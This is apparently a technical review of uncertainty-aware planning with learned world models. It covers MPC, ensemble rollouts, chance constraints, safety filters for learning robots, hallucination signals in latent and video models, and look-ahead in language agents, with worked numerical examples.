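A planner can act on its doubts before each step by keeping further from danger where its model is uncertain, and after each step by comparing the predicted result with the real one. Safety margins can prevent mistakes that the robot couldn't undo, but they are only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate used to set them. The comparison can expose errors that every model in an ensemble shares, but only after the robot has acted on them.

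### Replanning after every action

A planner that uses model predictive control (MPC) carries out only the first action of its best imagined sequence, then observes the new state and plans again. A hopper with a 25-step plan looks 0.2 seconds ahead but acts for only 0.008 seconds before replanning.

Each rollout starts from an observed state, so errors from earlier rollouts don't carry over. Suppose the model misplaces the robot by 1 cm per step and these errors add up. If the robot carries out a 50-step plan without using new observations, it ends half a metre from its predicted position. If it replans at every step, it is only 1 cm from its predicted position when it chooses its next action.

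Replanning doesn't correct the model, however. The first action depends on the score of the whole sequence, so a false reward predicted at step 30 can distort the robot's choice of action both now and at the next replan. Replanning also can't undo an action. Once a hopper has jumped, no joint torque can change the path of its centre of mass until it lands, however accurate the next observation is.

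### Twenty imagined futures for each plan

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) combined MPC with an ensemble of five probabilistic networks. The algorithm, PETS, chooses actions without learning a policy. It draws action sequences from a probability distribution, shifts the distribution towards the sequences that scored well, and draws again.

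To score a sequence, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called *particles*. At each step, one of the five networks predicts a bell curve for each particle's next state, from which PETS samples it. The TS1 version randomly chooses a network for each particle at every step, while TS∞ keeps the same network for a particle throughout the rollout.

The choice between TS1 and TS∞ matters if, for example, one of five networks predicts that a certain lean slowly turns into a fall. Under TS∞, with 20 particles split evenly among the networks, four follow that prediction to the end. Under TS1, each particle uses that network on only about one step in five, and the other networks' predictions may keep it upright. TS∞ also lets the planner separate randomness, which appears as spread among particles that share a network, from ignorance, which appears as spread between the networks' averages.

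PETS reached the final performance of PPO, a model-free algorithm, in fewer than 100 attempts on each of four simulated tasks. On HalfCheetah, it needed an eighth as much data as SAC. Chua and colleagues then varied the type of model and the way particles carried uncertainty through the rollout. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, and a single deterministic network did worst. Changing how the particles moved made only a minor difference, so most of the benefit seems to have come from a better model rather than from how the planner used uncertainty.

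The PETS planner isn't cautious, because it scores an action sequence by the average return of its particles, and a sequence can have a good average even if some particles end in disaster. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), which builds on PETS, points out that each particle has its own predicted reward, computed from its whole path. A planner can therefore look at the full range of outcomes.

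| Plan | Returns of the 20 particles | Average | Average minus 0.4 standard deviations | Worst particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hop | 20 get 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Risky sprint | 18 get 14, 2 get −20 | 10.6 | 6.5 | −20 |
| Possible shortcut | 18 get 10, 2 get 44 | 13.4 | 9.3 | 10 |

When the shortcut isn't available, a planner that uses averages chooses the sprint, even though the hopper falls in a tenth of its imagined futures. A penalty on the spread rules out the sprint, but also the shortcut, which is never worse than the steady hop. The sprint and the shortcut have the same standard deviation, so the penalty treats good surprises like bad ones. Ranking plans by their worst particle avoids that problem but ignores how likely the bad outcome is.

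Twenty particles are also a small sample. If each particle has an independent 5% chance of falling, there is a 36% chance that none of them falls. A planner that compares hundreds of sequences will tend to pick one whose particles happened not to fall, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse.

### Margins that widen with uncertainty

Control engineers usually handle danger with constraints instead of penalties. The planner rejects every plan that breaks a constraint, however large the predicted reward.

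A *chance constraint* requires a predicted state to stay within its limits with at least a given probability. Suppose a robot plans to stay 0.5 m from a wall, and the variance of its predicted position grows by 0.0025 square metres per step. After n steps, the standard deviation is 0.05√n metres. Under a bell curve, 95% of outcomes lie less than 1.645 standard deviations towards the wall, so the planner requires

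$$1.645 \times 0.05\sqrt{n} \;\le\; 0.5$$

This holds up to n = 36.9, so the plan can last 36 steps. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Longest plan |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, 95% margin | 36 steps |
| Independent errors, 99% margin | 18 steps |
| The same unknown error at every step, 95% margin | 6 steps |
| Independent errors, and the robot corrects a tenth of its deviation at each step, 95% margin | No limit |

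Repeated errors matter most for a learned model. If the model underestimates how far the robot slides, it will probably do so at every step. The errors then won't cancel, and the standard deviation will grow in proportion to n instead of √n. Understated uncertainty is also a problem. If the true standard deviation is twice the predicted one, the chance of being past the wall at step 36 is about 20%. Even with correct estimates, the chance of touching the wall at some point in the 36 steps could be nearly 10%, because the constraint limits the risk at each step separately.

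The last row shows that the margin levels off at 0.19 m if the robot will observe and correct its position along the way. *Robust tube MPC* builds these corrections into the plan. It assumes that disturbances have a known maximum size and surrounds the planned path with a tube that contains every state the robot could reach. A second controller steers the robot back towards the planned path, which keeps the tube from growing too wide. The planner accepts a path only if the whole tube satisfies the constraints.

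Gaussian-process MPC takes the width of the margin from the Gaussian process's own uncertainty, so the margin widens when a plan enters unfamiliar states, as in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017). Wang and Zhang (2024), in *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control*, distinguish this from control that uses only the Gaussian process's average prediction and ignores its uncertainty. They also derive how the uncertainty passes from one step to the next. If the next position is the current position s plus a change Δ, then

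$$\mathrm{Var}(s+\Delta) = \mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,\Delta)$$

The covariance term is easy to forget, but a planner that left it out would calculate that feedback increases uncertainty. When the robot corrects a tenth of its deviation, the change is −0.1 times the deviation. The first two terms, the variances of the deviation and of the change, add up to 1.01 times the old variance. The covariance term reduces the total to 0.81 times the old variance.

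In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) constructed intervals that contain the true path with high probability, without assuming that the model's errors are independent. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how regular the true dynamics are.

They also required every plan to end in a *terminal set*, a group of states in which a known controller can keep the robot safe. Suppose the planner finds a ten-step plan and the robot carries out the first action. If the next search fails, the robot can safely carry out the other nine actions and then switch to the known controller, as long as its real state has stayed inside the predicted intervals. For a wheeled robot, the terminal set might be the states in which it is standing still. A hopper in mid-air can't stop, so its plan would have to include the landing.

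### Filters around a learning agent

A *safety filter* applies these ideas to an agent that is still learning. The agent proposes an action, and the filter changes it only if it can't find a safe way to continue afterwards. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, built such a filter, UPSi, around a neural-network ensemble. For a proposed action a, it searches for a sequence u<sub>0</sub>, ..., u<sub>N−1</sub> that minimizes

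$$\|a - u_0\|^2$$

subject to four constraints. The predicted tube must stay within the safe states, the actions must stay within their allowed range, the tube must end in the terminal set, and the model must be certain enough all along the way.

UPSi measures certainty with Infoprop's ratio K, the share of the predicted variance that comes from the environment. The K of 0.8 from the earlier example with a small model error would pass UPSi's threshold of 0.7 in the cart-and-pole task but fail its threshold of 0.9 in the drone task. Because K is a ratio, the same disagreement between the networks passes more easily where they predict more noise, even if they predict that noise only because they fit the data badly.

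Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the full version of the tube contains every state the robot could reach if Infoprop's assumptions about bias and noise hold inside the certain region. They tested this on a cart with a pole, using a well-trained model and known limits on the noise and on how sharply the dynamics change, and all 100,000 simulated paths stayed within the predicted tube.

The learning experiments used a simplified filter. It had an approximate tube without the correcting controller, checked certainty only along the central path, and let the search break constraints for a large penalty. These changes remove the guarantee. The table compares UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter that has no certainty constraint.

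| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps without a safe plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Training steps without a safe plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Actions UPSi changed in evaluation | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Probability covered by UPSi's tube | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| UPSi's computing time per action | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.68 s | 10–26 s |

UPSi broke fewer safety limits than XMPSC during training, and its agents earned about as much reward as unfiltered agents. But a real drone can't wait ten seconds for its next command. The drone's tube covered only 40% of the predicted distribution, so the good safety record doesn't show that the calculated margins were wide enough.

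*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) avoids the slow search by training the filter in advance. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, learns a filter policy that divides the possible actions in each state into an allowed side and a blocked side. If the agent proposes a blocked action, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed one.

The filter trains entirely on imagined rollouts. It earns 1 point for each step that is both safe and certain. When a rollout fails or becomes too uncertain, the filter gets −1/(1−γ) and the rollout ends. A small extra cost for blocking actions discourages it from blocking more than it needs to. If Q is the filter's value in some state, the expected time until a rollout fails or becomes too uncertain is at least

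$$\log_\gamma\!\left(\frac{1-(1-\gamma)Q}{2}\right)$$

With γ = 0.99, a value of 0 means at least 69 steps and a value of 90 means at least 298. These figures hold only inside the model and only if Q is accurate, so they aren't guarantees for the real robot.

Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the comparison methods, both on the simulated Walker and on a task in which a cart had to carry an upright pole to a distant goal. On the cart task, it failed at most once in each of ten training runs. Infoprop's agent, which had no safety filter, earned higher returns on both tasks but failed far more often.

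Filters can also work from camera images. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one, UNISafe, in a latent world model. Its value function estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it does its best to stay safe. Leaving out discounting, the value of a latent state z is

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

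where ℓ(z) is negative in a failed state and z′ is the predicted next state. The minimum means that an imagined recovery can't cancel an earlier failure. UNISafe also makes ℓ negative when the ensemble's uncertainty about a transition passes a threshold, which it sets from held-out recordings.

This second condition addresses cases where the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome. In a test with a simulated car, the training data contained no examples of the car entering a dangerous region. When the car was about to drive in, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place elsewhere in the picture. The predicted state looked familiar and harmless, so a filter that checked only predicted states would have approved the action. UNISafe checks the transition, which was unfamiliar.

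Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with a filter for known failures only, and 20% with UNISafe. With a filter that used COMBO's conservative training loss instead of an uncertainty estimate, the arm still failed 41% of the time. On a real arm playing Jenga, they replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower over, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter for known failures did.

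UNISafe still relies on a latent model's disagreement as a sign of error, and Seo and colleagues warn that predictions can be wrong even for familiar transitions.

### Shifting weight to the value function

A planner can also respond to doubt by changing how much each part of a rollout counts. In Du, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ELVIS*, the planner always imagines 15 steps in a latent model but varies its reliance on the later ones. It scores a rollout backwards from the end with

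$$G_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\Big[(1-\lambda_t)\,\bar V(\hat s_{t+1}) + \lambda_t\, G_{t+1}\Big]$$

where V̄ is the average estimate of several value functions. Suppose the next reward is 1, the value functions average 50, and the rest of the rollout predicts 70. With γ = 0.99, the score is 68.3 if λ is 0.9 and 60.4 if λ is 0.5. A smaller λ therefore works like a gradual truncation.

ELVIS lowers λ when the average value plus a multiple of the value functions' disagreement is high. A promising state can therefore lower λ even if all the value functions agree about it, so λ doesn't reflect doubt alone. Surprisingly, ELVIS relies more on the value functions' average when they disagree, even though disagreement means at least some of them are wrong. Du and colleagues reason that once a rollout has reached a valuable but uncertain state, imagining further mostly adds noise. That may often be true,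 but the rule never compares the dynamics model's error with the value function's.

In the paper's tests on 14 visual tasks from the Control Suite, ELVIS came first or second on every task against TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. It did clearly better with a 15-step horizon than with a 5-step one, and its performance dropped sharply when λ no longer depended on the value functions.

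Du and colleagues also trained ELVIS to spray sand evenly in a simulator, then used it on a real robot without further training. Dust often hid the surface from the camera. ELVIS left a typical roughness of 2.2 mm and wasted 6% of the sand, compared with 9.3 mm and 25% for DreamerV3 and 16.3 mm and 47% for TD-MPC2. We can't credit these differences to ELVIS's use of uncertainty alone, because the methods differ in other ways. TD-MPC2 has no long-term memory of what it saw before the dust rose, and DreamerV3 doesn't plan while it runs. ELVIS also searches around several distinct plans at once, so it doesn't average a path to the left with a path to the right.

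### Checking predictions against reality

All these methods estimate error before it happens. A running robot can also check its predictions against what actually happens. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a *world action model*, a large network that predicts a sequence of actions together with the camera images they should produce. Each call to the network is slow, so robots usually carry out a fixed number of actions before calling it again.

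Wang and colleagues added a small network, the verifier, that runs while the robot moves. It takes in the latest camera image, the predicted images, the remaining actions and the task instruction, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The robot replans when the score falls below 0.5. Each check takes 0.015 seconds because the verifier reuses the stored predictions. The table gives averages over six tasks on a two-armed robot.

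| When the robot replans | Success | Time per task | Calls to the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 16 actions | 65.8% | 84.4 s | 25.4 |
| After 64 actions | 61.7% | 38.8 s | 6.4 |
| After at most 64, or earlier if the verifier's score is low | 75.0% | 41.1 s | 6.6 |

The verifier added little time and only 0.2 calls per task compared with fixed 64-action plans, so it helped mainly by choosing better moments to replan. The gain was much smaller in simulation. With varied scenes, success over 50 tasks was 88.2% with the verifier and 87.4% with fixed 64-action plans. Replanning after every 16 actions with the same model did worse, at 83.8%. More frequent replanning is not always better, perhaps because it can interrupt a good approach halfway through.

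Simply measuring the difference between the predicted and real images also worked less well than the verifier. A cup can stand a few centimetres from where the model predicted without affecting the plan, while a slight change in grip can ruin it. The verifier learned to distinguish such cases by training on successful attempts, failed attempts and recorded actions that Wang and colleagues had deliberately corrupted. It may miss failures unlike any of these examples. On five hard simulated tasks, success fell from 76.4% to 72.4% when the verifier couldn't see the latest image, below the 74.0% for fixed 64-action plans.

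Wang and colleagues also compared the verifier's decisions with the outcomes of matching simulated attempts without it. Those attempts failed in 77.8% of the cases where it would have replanned and in 31.6% of the cases where it would have continued. The second figure is high, though some of those failures may have had causes that arose later.

Comparing predictions with real outcomes can reveal an error that every network in an ensemble shares, which comparing the networks with each other cannot. If five networks all wrongly predict that the floor has good grip, the first slip contradicts them all. Checking against real outcomes can also catch events that no model could have predicted, such as a person moving the cup.

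Comparing predictions with observations catches an error too late when the first visible sign is the damage, or when the robot no longer has time to respond. Suppose a robot needs 0.4 m to stop and first detects that it is sliding when it is 0.3 m from a wall. It hits the wall even though the detection is correct. Only a margin chosen in advance could have prevented the collision. A match between prediction and observation is also weak evidence about the rest of the plan. The first ten steps may go exactly as predicted because they cross familiar ground, while the eleventh enters a region where the model is wrong.

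### When caution gets in the way

A common objection to cautious planning is that the robot may stop doing anything useful. Seo and colleagues saw this happen when they replaced UNISafe's uncertainty measure with the plain spread of the networks' average predictions. Failures fell slightly, from 20% to 18%, but the arm ran out of time in 28% of attempts, up from 8%. It succeeded in only 54%, fewer than with no filter at all. They think this happened because the replacement measure doesn't properly separate randomness from ignorance.

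Growing margins can have the same effect. At 0.25 m from a wall, the 95% margin from the earlier example allows only nine steps, so a robot that needs 20 steps to get through a doorway would never start. A backup plan makes this less of a problem, because before moving the robot only needs a plan that reaches a safe stopping point within nine steps. After each step, it can observe its position and plan again with a fresh margin. Where no such stopping point exists, as in a long jump, the planner has to accept the risk or give up the task.

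Caution can also keep an agent from collecting the data it needs to become less cautious. Dyna-SAuR tries to avoid this by retraining its model on the new data after each round, which enlarges the region where the model is certain, and then training a less restrictive filter. On the cart task, the initial data came from far from the goal, but the certain region grew until the cart could reach the goal. On Walker, which has 17 state variables, the region grew less and performance stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues suggest that the agent could explore to improve its model, which would mean approaching uncertain states on purpose while a safe way back still exists.

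## Do the warning signals work in image, video and language world models?

Warning signals that work on measured states are less reliable when an agent imagines images, video or text, because a rollout can depart from what would really happen and still look normal. In the type of world model used in Dreamer, ensemble disagreement returned to normal levels while the true error stayed high. Some newer signals have done better, though several of the tests were small. Few studies have tested whether agents built on language models can tell a good simulation from a bad one.

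### Imagining in a compressed state

A robot that sees through a camera receives far more than eleven numbers. Even a color image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288, many of which describe the floor and the background. A latent world model compresses each image into a much shorter *latent state* and learns how that state changes.

Dreamer uses a *recurrent state-space model* (RSSM). Its latent state combines a memory, which carries information forward from earlier steps, with a random part, which represents whatever the memory can't determine. The RSSM can estimate the next random part in two ways. Its *representation model* uses the new camera image, while its *transition model* predicts that result without the image. Training makes the two estimates more similar and teaches other networks to reconstruct the image and predict the reward from the latent state.

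While the robot is running, each new image corrects the latent state. An imagined rollout has no new images, so the transition model runs on its own predictions, and Dreamer's policy and value function learn from them.

Suppose the hopper leans back by 0.18 radians, further than in any recording. A model of measured states may soon predict absurd velocities, and the networks in an ensemble will probably disagree about them. The RSSM's transition model has only learned to produce latent states like those encoded from real images, so a few imagined steps after the lean, it may produce the state of an ordinary hop. Every network in the ensemble predicts ordinary hops well, so their predictions agree. Each later step follows plausibly from the one before, even though the real hopper has fallen.

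### Disagreement that fades while the error remains

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, looked for this effect in four Control Suite tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a simulated cheetah, hopper and walker run or hop. They trained Dreamer five times on each task, for a million steps per run, using two versions of the RSSM. Alongside Dreamer, they trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state, and measured how much these networks disagreed using the same kind of divergence as MACURA.

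The researchers collected 50-step rollouts from each trained agent, starting from 1,000 random states. They picked the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones, and ran ten new rollouts from each. To find the true error, they trained a decoder to recover the robot's body position from the latent state, ran the imagined actions in the simulator, and compared the decoded positions with the simulated ones.

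In rollouts from unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar starts, where it stayed low throughout. Position error built up in both groups. An agent that watched only the disagreement would have concluded that the first group was becoming more accurate and that the second had been accurate all along.

Some of the measured error comes from the imperfect decoder. That can't explain why the error grew, because one-step predictions from image-corrected states stayed accurate from familiar starts with the same decoder. Berger and colleagues also chose the unfamiliar starts for their extreme disagreement, and extreme values tend to fall at the next measurement whatever the model does. This may explain part of the early drop in disagreement, but not why disagreement didn't rise again as the error grew.

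Berger and colleagues ran each imagined action sequence in the simulator and found that the model also systematically overestimated the reward, while one-step predictions from image-corrected states were accurate. If the familiar states that rollouts drift towards are mostly those of a well-trained gait, the model will predict the rewards of a good run for a rollout that should end in a fall. The policy had also trained in the same model, so ordinary model exploitation could have added to the overestimate.

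Berger and colleagues call the drift an *attractor* effect, but they are more cautious about this interpretation than about their measurements. Their evidence is two-dimensional maps of the latent states, where rollouts from unfamiliar starts bend towards the common paths. They drew these maps for the best run on each task and describe the results as "observations rather than definitive findings". They say only that the attracting regions appear to coincide with high rewards. They suspect the cause is how such models learn to compress, but leave a formal account of the mechanism to future work. If they are right, better uncertainty estimates alone would not fix the drift.

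### Why a filter can still help

In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a group of small predictors and use their disagreement to exclude unreliable latent rollouts from policy training. They also give the agent a bonus for exploring places where the predictors differ. They report that the method outperformed earlier ones in a driving simulator, the Control Suite, Atari games and a set of memory mazes.

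Both results can hold. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement responds to an unfamiliar state when the model first encounters it, so a filter can catch the first bad steps of a rollout even if it would miss the later ones. Dreamer also usually imagines only about 15 steps, so hidden error has less time to grow than it does over 50. And the exploration bonus may account for much of the improvement, because it leads the agent to collect real data where the model is weak. A better final score doesn't show whether the filter or the bonus produced it, or whether the filter removed the rollouts with the largest errors.

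How a filter treats the steps after an alarm matters more in a latent model. Suppose disagreement over six imagined steps runs 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5. A filter that checks each step separately drops the first two and keeps the other four. That suited M2AC, which trained on each step separately, but Dreamer adds up rewards along the rollout to estimate the value of the starting state. If the last four steps describe an ordinary hop that the real robot could never have reached, their rewards don't belong in that sum. Ending the rollout at the first alarm keeps those rewards out. So does Infoprop's second limit, which adds up the information lost and so doesn't reset when the rollout returns to familiar states.

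*Intercepting the Future* (2026) uses a stopping rule for a robot arm that handles moving objects. The model draws several samples of each future latent state and halts the rollout when their variance exceeds the 90th percentile of variances on the training data, or after ten steps. Rollouts therefore run longer during steady motion than after a collision. Because all the samples come from one model, their variance mixes randomness in the environment with uncertainty from gaps in what the model has learned. It could also shrink, as disagreement between models can, if every sample drifted to the same familiar state.

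### Counting the evidence behind a prediction

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LucidWM, a method in which the transition model makes each prediction and also estimates how much experience supports it.

Many recent latent models, including DreamerV3, describe the random part of the state with a set of categories, and the transition model gives each category a probability. LucidWM reads the same outputs as amounts of *evidence*. If S is the total evidence over all K categories and W is a fixed constant, usually 2, the *doubt* is

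$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}$$

The model then gives the evidence a weight of 1 − u in its prediction and spreads the remaining u evenly over the categories. In the table, all the evidence supports the first of three categories.

| Evidence | Doubt | Final probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 198, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 99.3%, 0.3%, 0.3% |
| 8, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 86.7%, 6.7%, 6.7% |
| 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 46.7%, 26.7%, 26.7% |

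DreamerV3 always spreads 1% of its predicted probability evenly over all outcomes. In these terms, that is equivalent to having 198 pieces of evidence for every transition, including transitions the agent has never tried. The model can therefore make a very sharp prediction for a familiar posture and a familiar torque that never occurred together.

Fitting the data doesn't by itself make the evidence low where the agent has no experience, so LucidWM adds a second term to the training loss that pulls all evidence towards zero. Training the model to predict the transitions in the data keeps their evidence up, but nothing counteracts the pull elsewhere, so evidence there should fall. Wen and colleagues prove that this works when the model stores separate evidence for each pair of state and action. A neural network shares its parameters between pairs, so evidence for one pair can raise the evidence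 for another, and only experiments can show how closely the model's uncertainty matches the agent's lack of experience.

The other half of the method carries doubt forward. LucidWM gives each imagined step a trust value of about 1 − u and multiplies these values along the rollout. Fifteen steps with a trust of 0.98 leave 0.98¹⁵, or 0.74. If one of them has a trust of 0.3 instead, the result is 0.23. Later steps can't raise the product again, however familiar they look, whereas a single-step signal can return to normal when a rollout drifts back to an ordinary hop. Wen and colleagues also tried passing the doubt along inside the imagined state. On the running cheetah, the doubt at step 15 was then the same as at step 1, because each new step replaced what came before.

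During training, the trust sets how far each value target relies on the rollout:

$$R_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\Big[(1-\lambda\tau_{t+1})\,V(\hat s_{t+1}) + \lambda\tau_{t+1}\,R_{t+1}\Big]$$

Here τ is the trust in the step, and λ is a constant of 0.95. ELVIS uses a target of the same form but adjusts λ using its value functions. When LucidWM compares plans, it multiplies each imagined reward by the trust accumulated so far, without assigning the lost weight to anything else, so a large reward counts for little when trust is low. This is cautious only when rewards are positive, because low trust would shrink large penalties too.

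### How well the evidence signal performs

Wen and colleagues compared LucidWM with 17 other signals on four latent world models. In one test, they replaced the actions in a rollout with random ones, which should lead to unfamiliar states. LucidWM's doubt rose in all 16 combinations of model and task, and by a larger factor than any other signal. On DreamerV3's walker, it rose by 30%, while disagreement among five latent predictors rose by 4%. In another test, they opened a sealed room in a maze and compared pairs of frames, one from the new room and one from the old maze. On DreamerV3, LucidWM's doubt was higher for the new room in 77% of pairs. Disagreement among three independently trained models was higher for the new room in only 21% of pairs, so it usually ranked the two frames in the wrong order. The new room had familiar walls, and the models apparently predicted it with confidence.

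Predicting an error is harder than reacting to a change, and trust has a smaller advantage here. Wen and colleagues imagined 15 steps ahead from real states, discarded the least trusted fifth of the steps, and measured how much the average error of the rest fell. When they pooled all depths on three tasks, discarding the latest steps worked about as well as using trust. To control for depth, they then ranked steps only against others at the same depth. Over ten runs on four tasks, discarding steps by trust reduced the average error by 11.0%, compared with 3.6% for the spread of the predicted probabilities and nothing for depth. Trust therefore contains some information that a step counter doesn't, but simply limiting the length of rollouts provides much of the benefit.

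In the most striking result, LucidWM raised an alarm before each of 20 consecutive falls of the simulated cheetah, typically four steps ahead, while the spread of the same predictions gave no warning of any fall. But the sample is small. If the falls were independent, a detector that catches only 86% of falls would have a 5% chance of catching all 20. The count of detected falls also doesn't measure how often the alarm sounds when no fall follows.

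In a navigation test, researchers repainted the far half of a dead end after training. An agent using LucidWM's alarm walked into the dead end, turned around at step 24 and reached its goal at step 190. Without the alarm, but with the same weights and random seed, it circled in the dead end until step 262 and reached the goal at step 362. This comparison uses only one pair of runs. The alarm also responded to real camera frames rather than to an imagined future, and it helped because the repainted place happened to be a dead end. The same rule would presumably turn the agent away from a repainted corridor that led to the goal.

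A larger test in Crafter, a survival game, better shows how much trust adds to planning. At each step the agent imagined eight futures of 15 steps and took the first action of the best one. Weighting the rewards by trust changed its choice 43% of the time. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, deaths fell from 4.08 to 3.80 per run, about 7%. The improvement is probably real, but much smaller than the 20 falls would suggest.

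### Predicting hallucination in a video model

Video world models generate images, and their mistakes can look as convincing as their correct predictions. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model, closely based on Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated control tasks. Their full dataset has 210 tasks and 427 hours of video. Because they had the training data and could run every simulator, they could check where the model made errors.

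They found three kinds of hallucination. In the first, the model misperceives the starting image. Shown a new maze, it may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. The rollout then starts from the wrong state, which resembles the attractor effect at step zero. In the second, the model ignores the agent's action and shows a plausible future unaffected by it. In the third, the rollout shows an impossible event, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

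Hansen and Wang tested three signals that need no extra training:

- They decode a predicted latent state into an image, encode that image again, and measure how far the result is from the original state.
- The model refines each prediction over several small steps, and they measure how much its answer still moves in the later ones.
- They generate the same prediction from different random noise and measure the variance.

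Fast scenes raise all three signals, so each signal is divided by the usual amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the rollout's error, as high as the best results for ensembles on measured states.

Those sequences came from tasks in the training set and followed recorded actions. A planner searching for high rewards would pick less typical sequences, and the ensemble signals on HalfCheetah had become less accurate under that kind of selection. The first signal would also probably miss an imagined state that has drifted to a familiar but wrong scene. Decoding and re-encoding such a state should change it little, so the signal would stay low.

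Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination comes mainly from a shortage of data in some regions. Sampling all tasks equally during further training, instead of favoring those with the most video, improved all three signals and the accuracy of rollouts. They also sent the agent to collect data where the first signal was high. On ten new tasks, a planner using the pretrained model scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on 50 attempts per task collected this way, it scored 0.325, compared with 0.362 for the same amount of expert or human data. With data from random actions, the score fell to 0.228. Each score averages only three attempts per task. More data helps if it covers the right regions, and the first signal was a reasonable guide to them. This is untested on much larger models or real robots.

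*Learning to Be Uncertain* (ICLR 2026) builds the warning signal into pretraining. Its model learns from videos without recorded actions, so many futures are possible from any frame, and the range widens with time. An ensemble predicts frames at random distances into the future, and an extra loss encourages the predicted variance to grow with distance. After further training for control, the model did significantly better than earlier methods on the Control Suite and two sets of robot-arm tasks.

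Variance that must grow with the horizon can't fade in the way Berger and colleagues saw. But growth alone only tracks the number of imagined steps. The signal would be as high at the tenth step of an ordinary hop as at the tenth step after a stumble unless the model also learned to tell them apart, and better control scores don't show that it did.

### A slippery floor that the rollout doesn't register

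A rollout can also miss a change in the physics. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, argue that world models continue a movement from its positions and velocities without accounting for the forces that produce it. They average, over the rollout, the squared difference between each imagined state and the state that would follow if the robot kept its current velocity. If a walker's torso is 1.20 m high and falling at 0.4 m/s, constant velocity puts it at 1.19 m after 0.025 seconds. An imagined height of 1.25 m would add a squared difference of 0.0036.

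They applied this to a DreamerV3 model of the two-legged walker at 13 levels of friction. On slippery floors the real gait broke down, and the policy's reward fell from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1. The measure also changed with friction in the real physics, but it stayed flat within the margin of error in the model's 64-step rollouts, so the imagined walker moved in much the same way at every friction level.

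The name "kinematic" fits the result loosely. A model that merely continued each motion would score zero on this measure, but the imagined rollouts scored about 180 times higher than real motion over 16 steps and 30 times higher over 64. Schäfer and colleagues say the evidence is the flat response to friction, not the size of the score. But the response may be flat simply because the model saw only five real observations before each rollout, less than one full stride, and those didn't reveal how slippery the floor was. The test also covered only one robot, and only the height and vertical speed of its body.

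If the latent state doesn't record friction, nothing would make predictors that share this state disagree about it, and a rollout on ice will look as reliable to the agent as one on concrete. A planner that checks its predictions during execution would detect the error at the first real slip.

Schäfer and colleagues also trained a policy on 64-step rollouts instead of the usual 15. Training was unstable and the reward reached only about 400, compared with about 955. They don't claim that missing physics was the cause, since long rollouts can disrupt Dreamer's training for other reasons.

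### Language agents that look ahead

An agent built on a large language model can simulate an action in words by describing the current situation and the action, then having a language model write what would happen next. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such text world models, distinguishes two uses while an agent is acting. The model can generate possible futures for the agent to choose from, or it can check an action the agent has already proposed. *From Word to World* (2025) found that language models trained on enough examples of an environment can keep track of it over long rollouts, but this depends on how well the examples cover the agent's behavior and how complex the environment is.

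The right length for such a rollout is the subject of work by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*. Their agent, ITP, chooses at every step how far to look ahead, including not at all. To teach it, they take a situation in which an expert's action a\* is known and show the agent imagined futures of different lengths k. The best length is the one that maximizes

$$\log p(a^* \mid s, \hat\tau^{(k)}) - \lambda k$$

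where p is the probability that the agent gives to the expert's action after seeing the imagined future, and λ here is a small charge for each imagined step. Suppose the probability is 0.20 with no look-ahead, 0.40 after one step, 0.60 after three and 0.55 after five. With λ = 0.1 the scores are −1.61, −1.02, −0.81 and −1.10, so the agent learns to look three steps ahead in situations like this one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the choice using real results.

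With an 8-billion-parameter model, ITP completed 88.6% of household tasks in the text-based simulation ALFWorld, compared with 82.1% for the best competing method. Without the reinforcement learning stage, it completed 71.4%. When the researchers fixed the rollout length instead, they found the same trade-off as with the hopper. Success peaked at three steps and then declined, while the share of correct facts in the imagined states fell as the rollouts got longer.

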